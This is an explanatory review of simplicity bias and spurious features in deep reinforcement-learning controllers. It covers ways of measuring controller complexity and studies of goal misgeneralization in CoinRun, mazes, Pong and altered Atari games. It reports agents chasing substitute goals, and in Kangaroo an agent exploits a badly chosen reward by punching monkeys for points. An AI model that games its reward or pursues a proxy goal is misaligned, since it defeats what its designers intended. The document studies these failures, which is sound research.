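# Simplicity bias in deep reinforcement-learning controllers and robustness to spurious features

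## What are controllers, spurious features and simplicity bias?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it. A thermostat is one, and so is the software that keeps a car in its lane. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns this rule by trial and error instead of engineers writing it. Engineers score the network's behaviour with a number, called the reward, and adjust the network to increase the total reward. These controllers play video games, drive simulated cars and move robot arms.

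A high training score does not show which inputs a controller uses to earn reward. The controller may depend on a spurious feature, one that merely accompanied reward in training, and so fail when that feature no longer accompanies reward. Simplicity could contribute to this problem or help prevent it. Training may settle on shortcuts because they are simple, or it may produce controllers that depend on accidental details, which a preference for simpler controllers would exclude.

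### How a controller learns

A controller learns in a loop. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward and a new observation. Computer scientists call the learner an agent and its rule for choosing actions a policy. Control theorists call the agent the controller and the environment the plant (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Here, "controller" and "policy" both mean the learned function from observations to actions.

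What the controller should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A policy that reaches the reward sooner therefore has a slightly higher return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. A controller can use Q directly by choosing the action with the highest Q.

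Nobody hands the learner these values, so it has to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning does this one step at a time. After moving from state s to state s′ and collecting reward r, the algorithm updates its estimate by

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where η is a small step size. Say the estimate for s is 5, the reward is 1, the estimate for s′ is 6 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and with η = 0.1 the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14. Of that target of 6.4, only 1 is reward that the algorithm has actually seen. The other 5.4 comes from its own guess about the next state, and an error there passes back to the states before it.

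Policy-gradient methods instead change the weights of the policy network directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. These updates are noisy because a single run may go well by luck, and the method then reinforces actions that had little to do with the result. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor) and comparing the result of each action with the critic's estimate. Two actor-critic algorithms appear throughout the literature on robustness. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from fresh experience and limits how much one update can change the policy.

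### Core and spurious features

For example, a controller might have to keep a car in its lane using only two actions, a nudge to the left and a nudge to the right. One input is the car's offset from the lane centre. Another is a roadside shadow that, because of a quirk in the training simulator, always falls on the side the car has drifted towards. The controller can steer according to the offset or away from the shadow. Both rules choose the same action every time in training, so they earn the same return and further training in that simulator cannot distinguish them.

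On a real road the sun is in a different position, so the shadow stays on the left. The rule based on the offset still works, but the one based on the shadow steers the car slightly to the right at every step until it leaves the road.

The offset is a core feature, meaning that it determines the right action both in training and after deployment. The shadow is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the right action in training but may not do so afterwards. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this distinction by writing an observation of state s as h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where f gives the part that stays the same across all versions of a task, g_θ gives the part that changes with the version θ, and h combines the two. A controller is robust to changes in g_θ if its actions do not vary with θ. A controller can also rely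 on both parts to different degrees. Song and colleagues show that, in a linear control problem with a single training version, a controller can take any share α of its signal from f and the remaining 1 − α from g_θ, and perform equally well.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on where the controller will operate. In a tunnel whose lamps reproduced the simulator's quirk, the controller could rely on the shadow.

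A controller that relies on the wrong input can lose nearly all of its performance when that input stops being reliable. A survey, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), includes an experiment in which ordinary PPO could use a shortcut. PPO scored 416 to 490 while the shortcut worked and 14 to 23 once it stopped working. A version that received only the core features scored about the same in both conditions, but this approach requires the designer to already know which features are core.

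### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a controller met in training and those it meets later. The car's sensors may grow noisy or fail, making the offset reading jitter while the road stays the same. The dynamics may change, as on a wet surface, where the same nudge moves the car differently. The car may meet new levels of the same task, which here means roads it has never driven. Or a correlation may break, as when the shadow moves but the road, tyres and sensors stay the same.

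*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides driving in a similar way. New locations change the starting state, weather and lighting change the observation, and road surfaces change the dynamics. Researchers often test controllers on new levels using Procgen, a suite of arcade games with randomly generated levels. They train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range. The generalisation gap is the drop from training return to test return. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a controller is good, since one that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Of the 55 benchmark environments catalogued in the survey, 42 vary the state and only 19 vary the dynamics.

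Broken correlations are unusual because each input can look familiar on its own. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, describe a self-driving car that trains in heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. Brightness and traffic both depend on human activity and the time of day, which the car does not observe, and neither causes the other. The car has trained in heavy traffic and in darkness, but never in both at once. Standard robust training prepares a controller for small random disturbances around the states it has seen, and heavy traffic at night lies far outside that range. Ding and colleagues argue that widening the range enough to include it would make the controller too cautious to be useful.

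Their experiments support this. They scaled scores so that plain SAC earns 1.00 in the unchanged task. In a driving task that broke the link between brightness and traffic, SAC fell to 0.56 and two variants trained with noise scored 0.55 and 0.54, no real difference given the spread between runs. A block-lifting task showed the split more clearly. Under slight sensor noise, a noise-trained variant scored 0.96 and plain SAC 0.77, but when a correlation broke, the noise-trained variants scored 0.31 and 0.51 and plain SAC 0.58. The method that Ding and colleagues designed against broken correlations scored 0.98 when the correlation broke, but only 0.44 under strong noise, about the same as plain SAC (0.46).

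In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) gathered benchmark results that support the same conclusion. A PPO controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lost 84% of its return when noise of size 0.10 was added to its observations and 34% when noise of the same nominal size was added to its actions. This comparison is rough, because the two disturbances may not be equally severe. In the driving simulator CARLA, a controller trained with SVEA, a method that trains on altered images, lost nothing in mild changes of weather but about 96% on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues class both as shifts in the starting state, so a result for one shift may not carry over even to another of the same kind.

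### Simplicity as a tendency and as a design choice

Reward could not choose between the offset and the shadow. Something else in the training process has to, and a leading candidate is simplicity.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks and their training to settle on simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's simplicity for classifiers by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The paper tested networks on datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the simplest feature, and scrambling the complex ones left their output unchanged. On some of the datasets, this happened even when the simplest feature was less accurate than the complex ones. These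 networks learned from fixed, labelled data, whereas a reinforcement learner gathers its own, so the finding does not automatically apply to reinforcement learning. Researchers also use other measures of simplicity.

A simplicity prior, by contrast, is a preference for simpler solutions that a designer adds through the training objective, the network or the form of the controller. Ding and colleagues tried one by giving SAC a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights in its first layer, which pushes the network to drop inputs it doesn't need. The penalty made SAC more robust where the correlation tied a relevant input to an irrelevant one, but did not help where it tied two relevant inputs together. In the driving example, the car can ignore the shadow, but it needs both brightness and traffic if both matter for driving.

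In practice, the terms "prior" and "bias" overlap. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats simplicity bias as a property of a network design, scores each design on it, and raises the score by deleting connections before training. Under the definitions used here, the deletion is a prior because a designer chose it, and the score measures the resulting network's bias.

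A second confusion does more damage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a study of training algorithms, defines spurious features as "simpler" features that predict well in training but do not generalise. That definition makes every spurious feature simple. Yet simplicity concerns how much work it takes to compute and use a feature, while spuriousness concerns whether its link with the right action will last. All four combinations occur, even for a car in its lane:

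| | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | The offset from the lane centre, supplied as one number | The side on which the shadow falls |
| **Complex** | The lane centre, inferred from worn and half-hidden markings in a camera image | A memorised set of trees and signs along the training roads, each tied to the correction needed there |

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, built an image task with one simple and one complex spurious feature. A classifier must tell whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape is the core feature, and its colour is the simple spurious one. The complex spurious feature is a watermark drawn from a large bank of random patterns, which the classifier must memorise to use. Shape is therefore more complex than colour but simpler than the watermarks. In their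 theory, a learner balances the length of a rule's description against the errors the rule leaves, and errors count for more as examples accumulate. With few examples the learner relies on colour, with more it moves to shape, and with a great many it may move to the watermarks. Simplicity bias is therefore harmful when it favours colour over shape, and protective later, when it delays the move from shape to the watermarks.

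Studies of trained controllers also report both simple and complex spurious features. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on game levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run right and mostly ignored coins placed elsewhere. The researchers expect such substitute goals to be easier to learn than the intended one, in part because they may use simpler features. Song and colleagues found that an agent playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* was sensitive to the on-screen timer, the clouds and the background textures, which together contain a lot of detail that a good player doesn't need. The timer is hard to classify as simple or complex, because it takes up a tiny patch of the screen but playing by it means storing what to do at each reading.

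Deep reinforcement learning has thus been criticised both for taking shortcuts that are too simple and for building controllers that are needlessly complex. These criticisms call for opposite remedies. A simplicity prior would make a controller rely more on the shadow on the car and less on the memorised trees.

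## How is the simplicity of a controller measured?

A simplicity prior requires a numerical measure of complexity to penalise, and researchers have proposed many. Some are based on a network's weights. Others are based on the function those weights compute, the controller's actions, or the length of a program that would produce those actions. The same controller can be simple by one measure and complex by another, so a claim that simple controllers are robust means little without a specified measure.

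### Weights

The easiest measure is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a controller. A thermostat has one or two. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) trained SAC with networks of 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. The number of parameters limits which functions a network could compute, but you can't tell from it which function the network does compute. Ten stacked linear layers of 1,000 units each contain about ten million weights, but together they compute a linear function that a single layer could compute. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) tested networks with random weights and found that wider layers did not make the resulting functions more complex.

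The local learning coefficient discounts weights that make no difference. It describes how much of the weight space around a trained controller performs about equally well. Consider all the slightly altered versions of the controller whose return falls short of the original's by less than a small tolerance ε. They fill a region of weight space whose volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ as ε shrinks, and the exponent λ is the coefficient.

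Suppose a controller has two weights, and moving them away from zero lowers its return by w₁² + w₂². Cutting the tolerated loss to a hundredth shrinks the region of weights within that tolerance to a hundredth of its area, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², then w₂ can take any value and the region shrinks only to a tenth, so λ = ½. Both controllers have two parameters, but the second counts as simpler because more of the weight settings near it perform almost as well.

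Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, applied this measure from supervised learning to reinforcement learning to study whether agents learn in stages. Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network, so the researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, the algorithm takes noisy steps that stay nearby and favour high return, and it records how much return these steps lose on average. A small loss indicates a large volume. The estimate depends on settings researchers choose, such as how tightly to hold the steps to the starting point. It can also change when behaviour does not. In a grid world, the estimate fell gradually late in training while the policy barely changed, which Elliott and colleagues attribute to the network finding a simpler way to represent the same policy.

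### The shape of the function

Teney and colleagues measured the function itself. They fed a network a regular grid of inputs, recorded the outputs and broke the result down into waves of different frequencies. If a_k is the size of the wave with frequency k, the complexity is the average frequency, weighted by size:

C = Σ k·a_k / Σ a_k.

A function made of a wave of size 0.9 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 0.1 at frequency 10 has C = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Jagged functions score higher than smooth ones. On networks with random weights, this score agreed closely with two alternatives, one based on polynomials and one on how well the list of outputs compresses.

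Lee and colleagues used the Fourier measure to compare network designs for reinforcement learning, including their own, SimBa. They gave each design 100 sets of random weights and averaged 1/C to get a simplicity score. The networks had two inputs and were untrained, so the scores describe a design before training, not what a trained controller computes. They defend this by citing evidence that a network's complexity before training correlates with its complexity afterwards. The grid also becomes impractical with many inputs. Theirs had 300 points along each of two inputs, or 90,000 in all. At the same resolution, a robot with 17 sensor readings would need about 10⁴² points, nearly all of them combinations of readings that it would never encounter.

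Effective degree avoids the grid. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, take two real data points, move in a straight line from one to the other, and record how the network's output changes on the way. They then fit the resulting curve with Chebyshev polynomials, a family that makes such fits numerically stable: T₀ = 1, T₁ = x, T₂ = 2x² − 1, T₃ = 4x³ − 3x and so on. If the fit gives T_k the coefficient c_k, then

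effective degree = Σ k·|c_k|, and normalised effective degree = Σ k·|c_k| / Σ |c_k|.

The network's score is the average over many lines. For example, two curves might have these coefficients:

| c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃ | Effective degree | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0, 0.1, 0 | 1.0 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2 | 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.8 | 2.8 / 1.6 = 1.75 |

The coefficients in each list add up to 1.6. The first curve is nearly a straight line, while the second gets most of its shape from the cubic term and so scores more than twice as high.

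The raw version depends on the scale of the output. Doubling every output in the first row raises its effective degree from 1.2 to 2.4, so a controller that issues stronger commands looks more complex even if its commands follow the same pattern. The normalised version fixes this but is sensitive to added constants. Adding 4 to every output turns c₀ into 4.5 and cuts the normalised score from 0.75 to 0.21, although the curve keeps its shape. Both versions also need real data to draw lines between, and the points along a line may be unrealistic, as with the midpoint between two camera images, which is a double exposure.

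### Does effective degree predict generalisation?

Zhang and colleagues tested effective degree on image classifiers. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset under 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, three times each. Effective degree correlated strongly and positively with the generalisation gap, which for a classifier is a drop in accuracy. Sharpness, which measures how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change, predicted the gap less well. The overall size of the weights correlated negatively with the gap. They reported whichever version of effective degree, raw or normalised, correlated better, which makes the result look slightly stronger, though they also used the best setting for sharpness.

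The measure also tracked a change within a single training run. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. Its effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked around the time the error on new examples dropped, and then fell.

None of these results is evidence about controllers, because controllers gather their own data and these networks don't. Zhang and colleagues used effective degree as a training penalty for game-playing agents, but they tested the penalty, not whether effective degree predicts which controllers generalise. The CIFAR-10 result also concerns test images of the same kind as the training images. A car that steers by the shadow would drive well on new roads in the same simulator, so it would have almost no generalisation gap there. The gap would appear only when the sun's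 position changed and the shadow moved.

### Information and regularity in behaviour

Mutual information measures how much an observation reveals about the action that follows. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, call it policy complexity. They estimate it by averaging log π(a|s) − log p(a) over the situations the agent meets, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. An equivalent formula is

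I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

H(A) is the entropy of the actions, which measures how uncertain an onlooker is about which action the controller will take if they know only how often each action occurs. H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker also knows the state.

A deterministic controller always takes the same action in the same state, so H(A|S) is zero and the mutual information equals H(A). *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) uses this shortcut to score trained controllers. For example, if a robot can move up, down, left or right, and its observations lead it to make each move a quarter of the time, it uses 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits per action. If the frequencies are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, it uses ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. A robot that always moves right uses 0 bits, and so does one that chooses among the four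 moves at random with equal probability, because its H(A) and H(A|S) are both 2 bits and the difference is zero.

The shortcut fails when actions depend on anything besides the observation. A robot that cycles through up, right, down and left by an internal clock has an action entropy of 2 bits but takes no information from its sensors. Saanum and colleagues also had to sort continuous actions into bins before counting, so the result depends on bin size, with finer bins giving more bits.

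Mutual information also depends on which states the agent visits, and because it is an average, it doesn't show where the agent uses its bits. Wu and Sims trained agents in two grid worlds with a penalty on these bits. The agents came to use very few bits in most states, but still used more beside holes and along the path above a cliff, where a wrong move had worse consequences. Mutual information also doesn't show which feature the bits come from. A car that nudges left half the time uses one bit per action whether it reads the offset or the shadow.

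*Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses another measure of action probabilities, LMC complexity, which combines their entropy with their distance from a uniform distribution. It is zero for both fully random and deterministic policies, so the deterministic robot that uses 2 bits per action has zero LMC complexity.

Entropy also doesn't depend on the order of the actions. Alternating left and right and choosing between them by coin toss both give an entropy of one bit per action, but only the first has a pattern. To capture such patterns, Saanum and colleagues measured the length of an action sequence after compression with LZ4, a common compression algorithm. They rounded the actions to steps of 0.01, and LZ4 replaced any stretch that had occurred before with a short reference to the earlier copy. The complexity of a new action is the length it adds to the compressed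 sequence.

The choice of compressor determines which sequences count as simple, as Saanum and colleagues acknowledge. LZ4 matches exact repeats, so it can miss the pattern in a steady rhythm with small variations. The measure reflects the task as well as the controller, because even a very simple steering rule produces irregular actions on an irregular road.

### Shortest programs

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on a particular compressor. It is the length K(x) of the shortest program that outputs a sequence x. The digits 1234567891011… show no obvious statistical pattern, but a very short program can print them, so K is small. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, whatever the sequence, though that amount can matter for short sequences. No algorithm can calculate K in general. Any program that prints x gives an upper bound, but there is no general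 way to tell whether a shorter one exists.

Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, nevertheless built planners around an estimate of K. Their planners look for the actions that maximise

total reward − β·K(action sequence),

where β sets the price of complexity. Planners usually solve such problems by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end and adds the reward of each step to the value of what follows. Stefansson and Johansson proved that this cannot work here, because K does not split into a cost for the present action plus a cost for the remaining ones. Whether an action adds complexity depends on the pattern around it.

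Two methods, COPS and SCAP, get around the problem. COPS first ignores complexity and uses dynamic programming to find every optimal action. It then searches among the optimal sequences, always extending the one with the lowest estimated K. This finds the simplest sequence as long as adding an action never lowers K, which is usually but not always true. SCAP splits the task into short stages and limits the complexity of each stage, which makes dynamic programming possible again.

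Stefansson and Johansson tested both on a robot crossing a square room. In a room of 60 by 60 cells, about 10³⁶ routes were equally short, and COPS found its first simple one after examining about a million partial routes. Its routes also looked simple to a human eye. Some went straight to a wall and then turned, and others alternated steadily between right and down. The estimates of K were less intuitive, because the simplest route scored 47.3 in a room that took 18 moves to cross and only 36.5 in one that took 38. They could not rule out that their estimation method caused this.

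SCAP showed that a strict limit can prevent a robot from reaching its goal. With stages of 12 moves, the tightest limit allowed only sequences that repeated one action 12 times. From some starting positions, a robot could never reach a goal in the middle of the room. Under a slightly looser limit, a robot got there by going up to the wall and coming back down, so each stage was simple but the whole route was needlessly complicated. These planners had an exact model of a room in which nothing happened by chance, so the results do not show whether simple plans withstand disturbances.

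Program length is easier to measure when the controller is already a program. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method that evolves controllers made of if-then rules, and measures complexity as the total number of conditions across all the rules. This count applies to the program as written, which may not be the shortest one with the same behaviour. It also depends on which conditions are available. If "the shadow is on the left" is a ready-made condition, it counts the same as "the car is left of centre", however much image processing detecting the shadow takes.

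### The same controllers, ranked differently

Three deterministic controllers show how much these measures can differ. The first makes a robot walk by moving its joints in a fixed sine wave, the second is the ten-layer linear network described above, and the third steers a car left when the offset is positive and right otherwise.

| | Sine-wave gait | Ten-layer linear network | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
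| **Parameters** | A few per joint | About ten million | One |
| **Effective degree, as a function of the observation** | Zero | Low | High |
| **Information taken from observations** | None | High if its commands vary finely | At most one bit per action |
| **Compressed length of actions** | Short if the wave repeats exactly | Long on irregular inputs | Depends on the road |

The sine-wave gait uses no information from its observations, yet its actions change constantly. It would score higher than a robot that stands still on a measure of how much actions vary over time, but the two would score the same on a measure of information taken from the sensors. Even the mutual information between observations and actions can mislead, because the robot's joint angles rise and fall with the wave, so an onlooker could predict its next action from them although the controller never reads them.

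The threshold rule is simpler than the linear network when measured in bits, but more complex when measured by effective degree. The network is far larger, but its output changes linearly between any two observations, while the threshold rule's output jumps. For a jump from −1 to 1 in the middle of a line, the Chebyshev coefficient at each odd degree k has size 4/(πk), so every odd degree adds 4/π, or about 1.27, to the raw effective degree, and the total keeps growing as the fit includes higher degrees. A penalty on effective degree would therefore push a controller towards gradual steering, while a penalty on bits would push it towards a few coarse commands.

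## Which wrong features have trained agents been found to use?

To find out which input a controller relies on, researchers train it while two features occur together, then separate the features and see which one its behaviour follows. A complexity score does not show this. Most of these experiments use video games, because researchers can move a coin, recolour an object or hide an opponent without changing the rest of the game.

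### Coins, corners and keys

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in the Procgen suite. The player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The levels varied widely, but the coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

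The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the training levels, and tested them on levels where it was always placed randomly. When only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents ran past the coin to the end far less often, and larger shares reduced this failure further. Because agents hit some coins by accident, the researchers also worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even the agent trained with every coin at the end missed the coin less often than that, so the coin had a small influence on it.

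"The end of the level" could mean either the furthest point to the right or the tall wall that stands there. To separate the two, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so the policy was moving right rather than heading for the wall. The critic's value estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they shared their image-processing layers.

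Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the agent still cleared the obstacles competently. Their formal definition compares the explanation that a run came from an agent pursuing some goal with the explanation that it came from a "device", a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. A run counts as goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and the agent explanation fits better. They tested the definition on constructed routes through a grid. The probability of coming from an agent was 0.9999 for a route to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for the wandering route of a policy that had memorised one path and started somewhere else. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so the claim that the agents in the games were competent rests on their visible behaviour.

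The same team changed a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training helped less than the randomly placed coins had. Agents kept using location until the region was quite large, probably because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to any cheese nearby.

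In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it was holding. The researchers suggest that keys became a goal partly because they gave more frequent signs of progress than chests.

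### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 trials where the red line did not block the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to rely on colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the agent may have gone to the gem simply because the line had vanished from its view. The game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, and this erased lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects so that both survived the shrinking, and used small mazes with no dead ends so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training one agent then took 40 minutes on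 a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of random events, including which levels the agent encounters. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most chose the gem. When the line was green instead, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most agents in both groups remained competent.

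The explanation is that a computer stores each pixel's colour as red, green and blue values, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel or the green one, and nothing in training favours either. If it uses only the red channel, it cannot detect a green line, so the yellow gem is its only target. But if it uses only the green channel, both objects appear equally bright, and its choice between them can depend on shape. An apparent preference for shape can thus begin with an arbitrary choice of channel.

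Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained and tested 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, offering each one a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose a yellow gem over a red line (R² = 0.56). Other causes could explain the rest. Shape probably also mattered to one agent, which chose the green line over the red line but the red line over the yellow gem.

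They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining competent. Most researchers train three or five agents and would almost certainly miss such a case.

A later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects in three colours and four shapes. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. The cross shape had the strongest influence and the colour black had the weakest. Brown and Young gave the agents images with four times as many pixels, which may have made shapes easier to tell apart.

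Each agent's preferences were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of pairs left out of the fitting. Most of the agents had trained on one object and then on another, and they were still drawn to features of the first object after the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A spurious feature learned early can therefore persist after the training that produced it and interfere with learning a better one. Each training sequence produced only one agent, though, and results depend on the random seed, so patterns across many agents are more reliable than any single case.

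### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reported a shortcut that nobody had suspected in Pong, a game in which two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The shortcut came to light because the paper's agents make decisions that a person can read. Each agent lists the objects on the screen with their positions, then calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. These objects and relations are called the "concept bottleneck" because the agent chooses its action from them alone. A small network learns to choose the actions, and an algorithm then converts it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests.

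The tree for Pong placed the agent's paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The rule works because the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the researchers think the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

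Ordinary deep networks have no readable tree to inspect, so Delfosse and colleagues tested them by changing the game. They made the opponent invisible but left it playing, and both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. This drop alone doesn't prove that the agents relied on seeing the opponent, because hiding a paddle makes every frame unfamiliar, and a network might fail on unfamiliar frames whatever it had been tracking.

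A second change avoids that problem. The opponent stays visible but stands still after it returns the ball, so its paddle looks normal but no longer follows the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on agents trained with six algorithms. On Pong's scale from −21 to 21, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, and the score of DQN, which learns Q-values, fell from 19 to −15. The score of an agent trained with IMPALA, an actor-critic method built to run on many machines, fell only from 9 to 6, which is within the spread between runs. Reliance on the opponent is therefore common, but training doesn't always produce it.

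Importance maps, a popular diagnostic tool, would not have revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but they don't show how the network uses the information there. For Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be playing sensibly.

Delfosse and colleagues removed the agent's reliance on the opponent by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the original, and could also play with the opponent hidden. In a separate test, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent. The deletion method requires a list of objects and a person who can tell which one is spurious. The researchers took their list from the game's memory, which a robot with a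 camera cannot do.

### Games made easier

To find out how widespread such failures are, Blüml and colleagues altered values in the memory of Atari games to make variations, most of them easier than the originals, and tested agents on 17 games without retraining them. Easier variations are useful because added difficulty cannot explain an agent's failure on them.

To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

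Agents mostly got worse, often drastically. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse still. These are typical scores before and after some of the changes:

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freeway:** all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| **Boxing:** the player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
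| **Breakout:** the paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| **Breakout:** all the blocks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| **Space Invaders:** the shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| **Kangaroo:** no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The performance drops that Blüml and colleagues report show that the agents depended on something the changes affected. They do not show what that was, or that the agents used it as a stand-in for something else. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

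In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. One variation stops the cars, which makes this trivial. In another, which stops them at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39, better than in the normal game, while IMPALA fell to 11. If both agents had learned to time their steps by the cars' movement, both should have done worse in both variations. Each may have learned its own rule, or some of the altered frames may have been too unlike anything in that agent's training.

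The Kangaroo result is instead explained by a badly chosen reward and need not involve a spurious feature. The designers meant the player to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that learns to punch monkeys is doing what it is rewarded for, and it loses its source of points when the monkeys are removed.

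In the follow-up *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which lets researchers change things they cannot reach through the originals' memory, such as the positions of Kangaroo's ladders. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again performed worse under most changes, including simplifications and swaps that changed only how objects looked. The team warns, though, that some changes alter the objective, difficulty or best strategy, and so do not test generalisation cleanly. They recommend reporting changes to visuals, dynamics and rewards separately.

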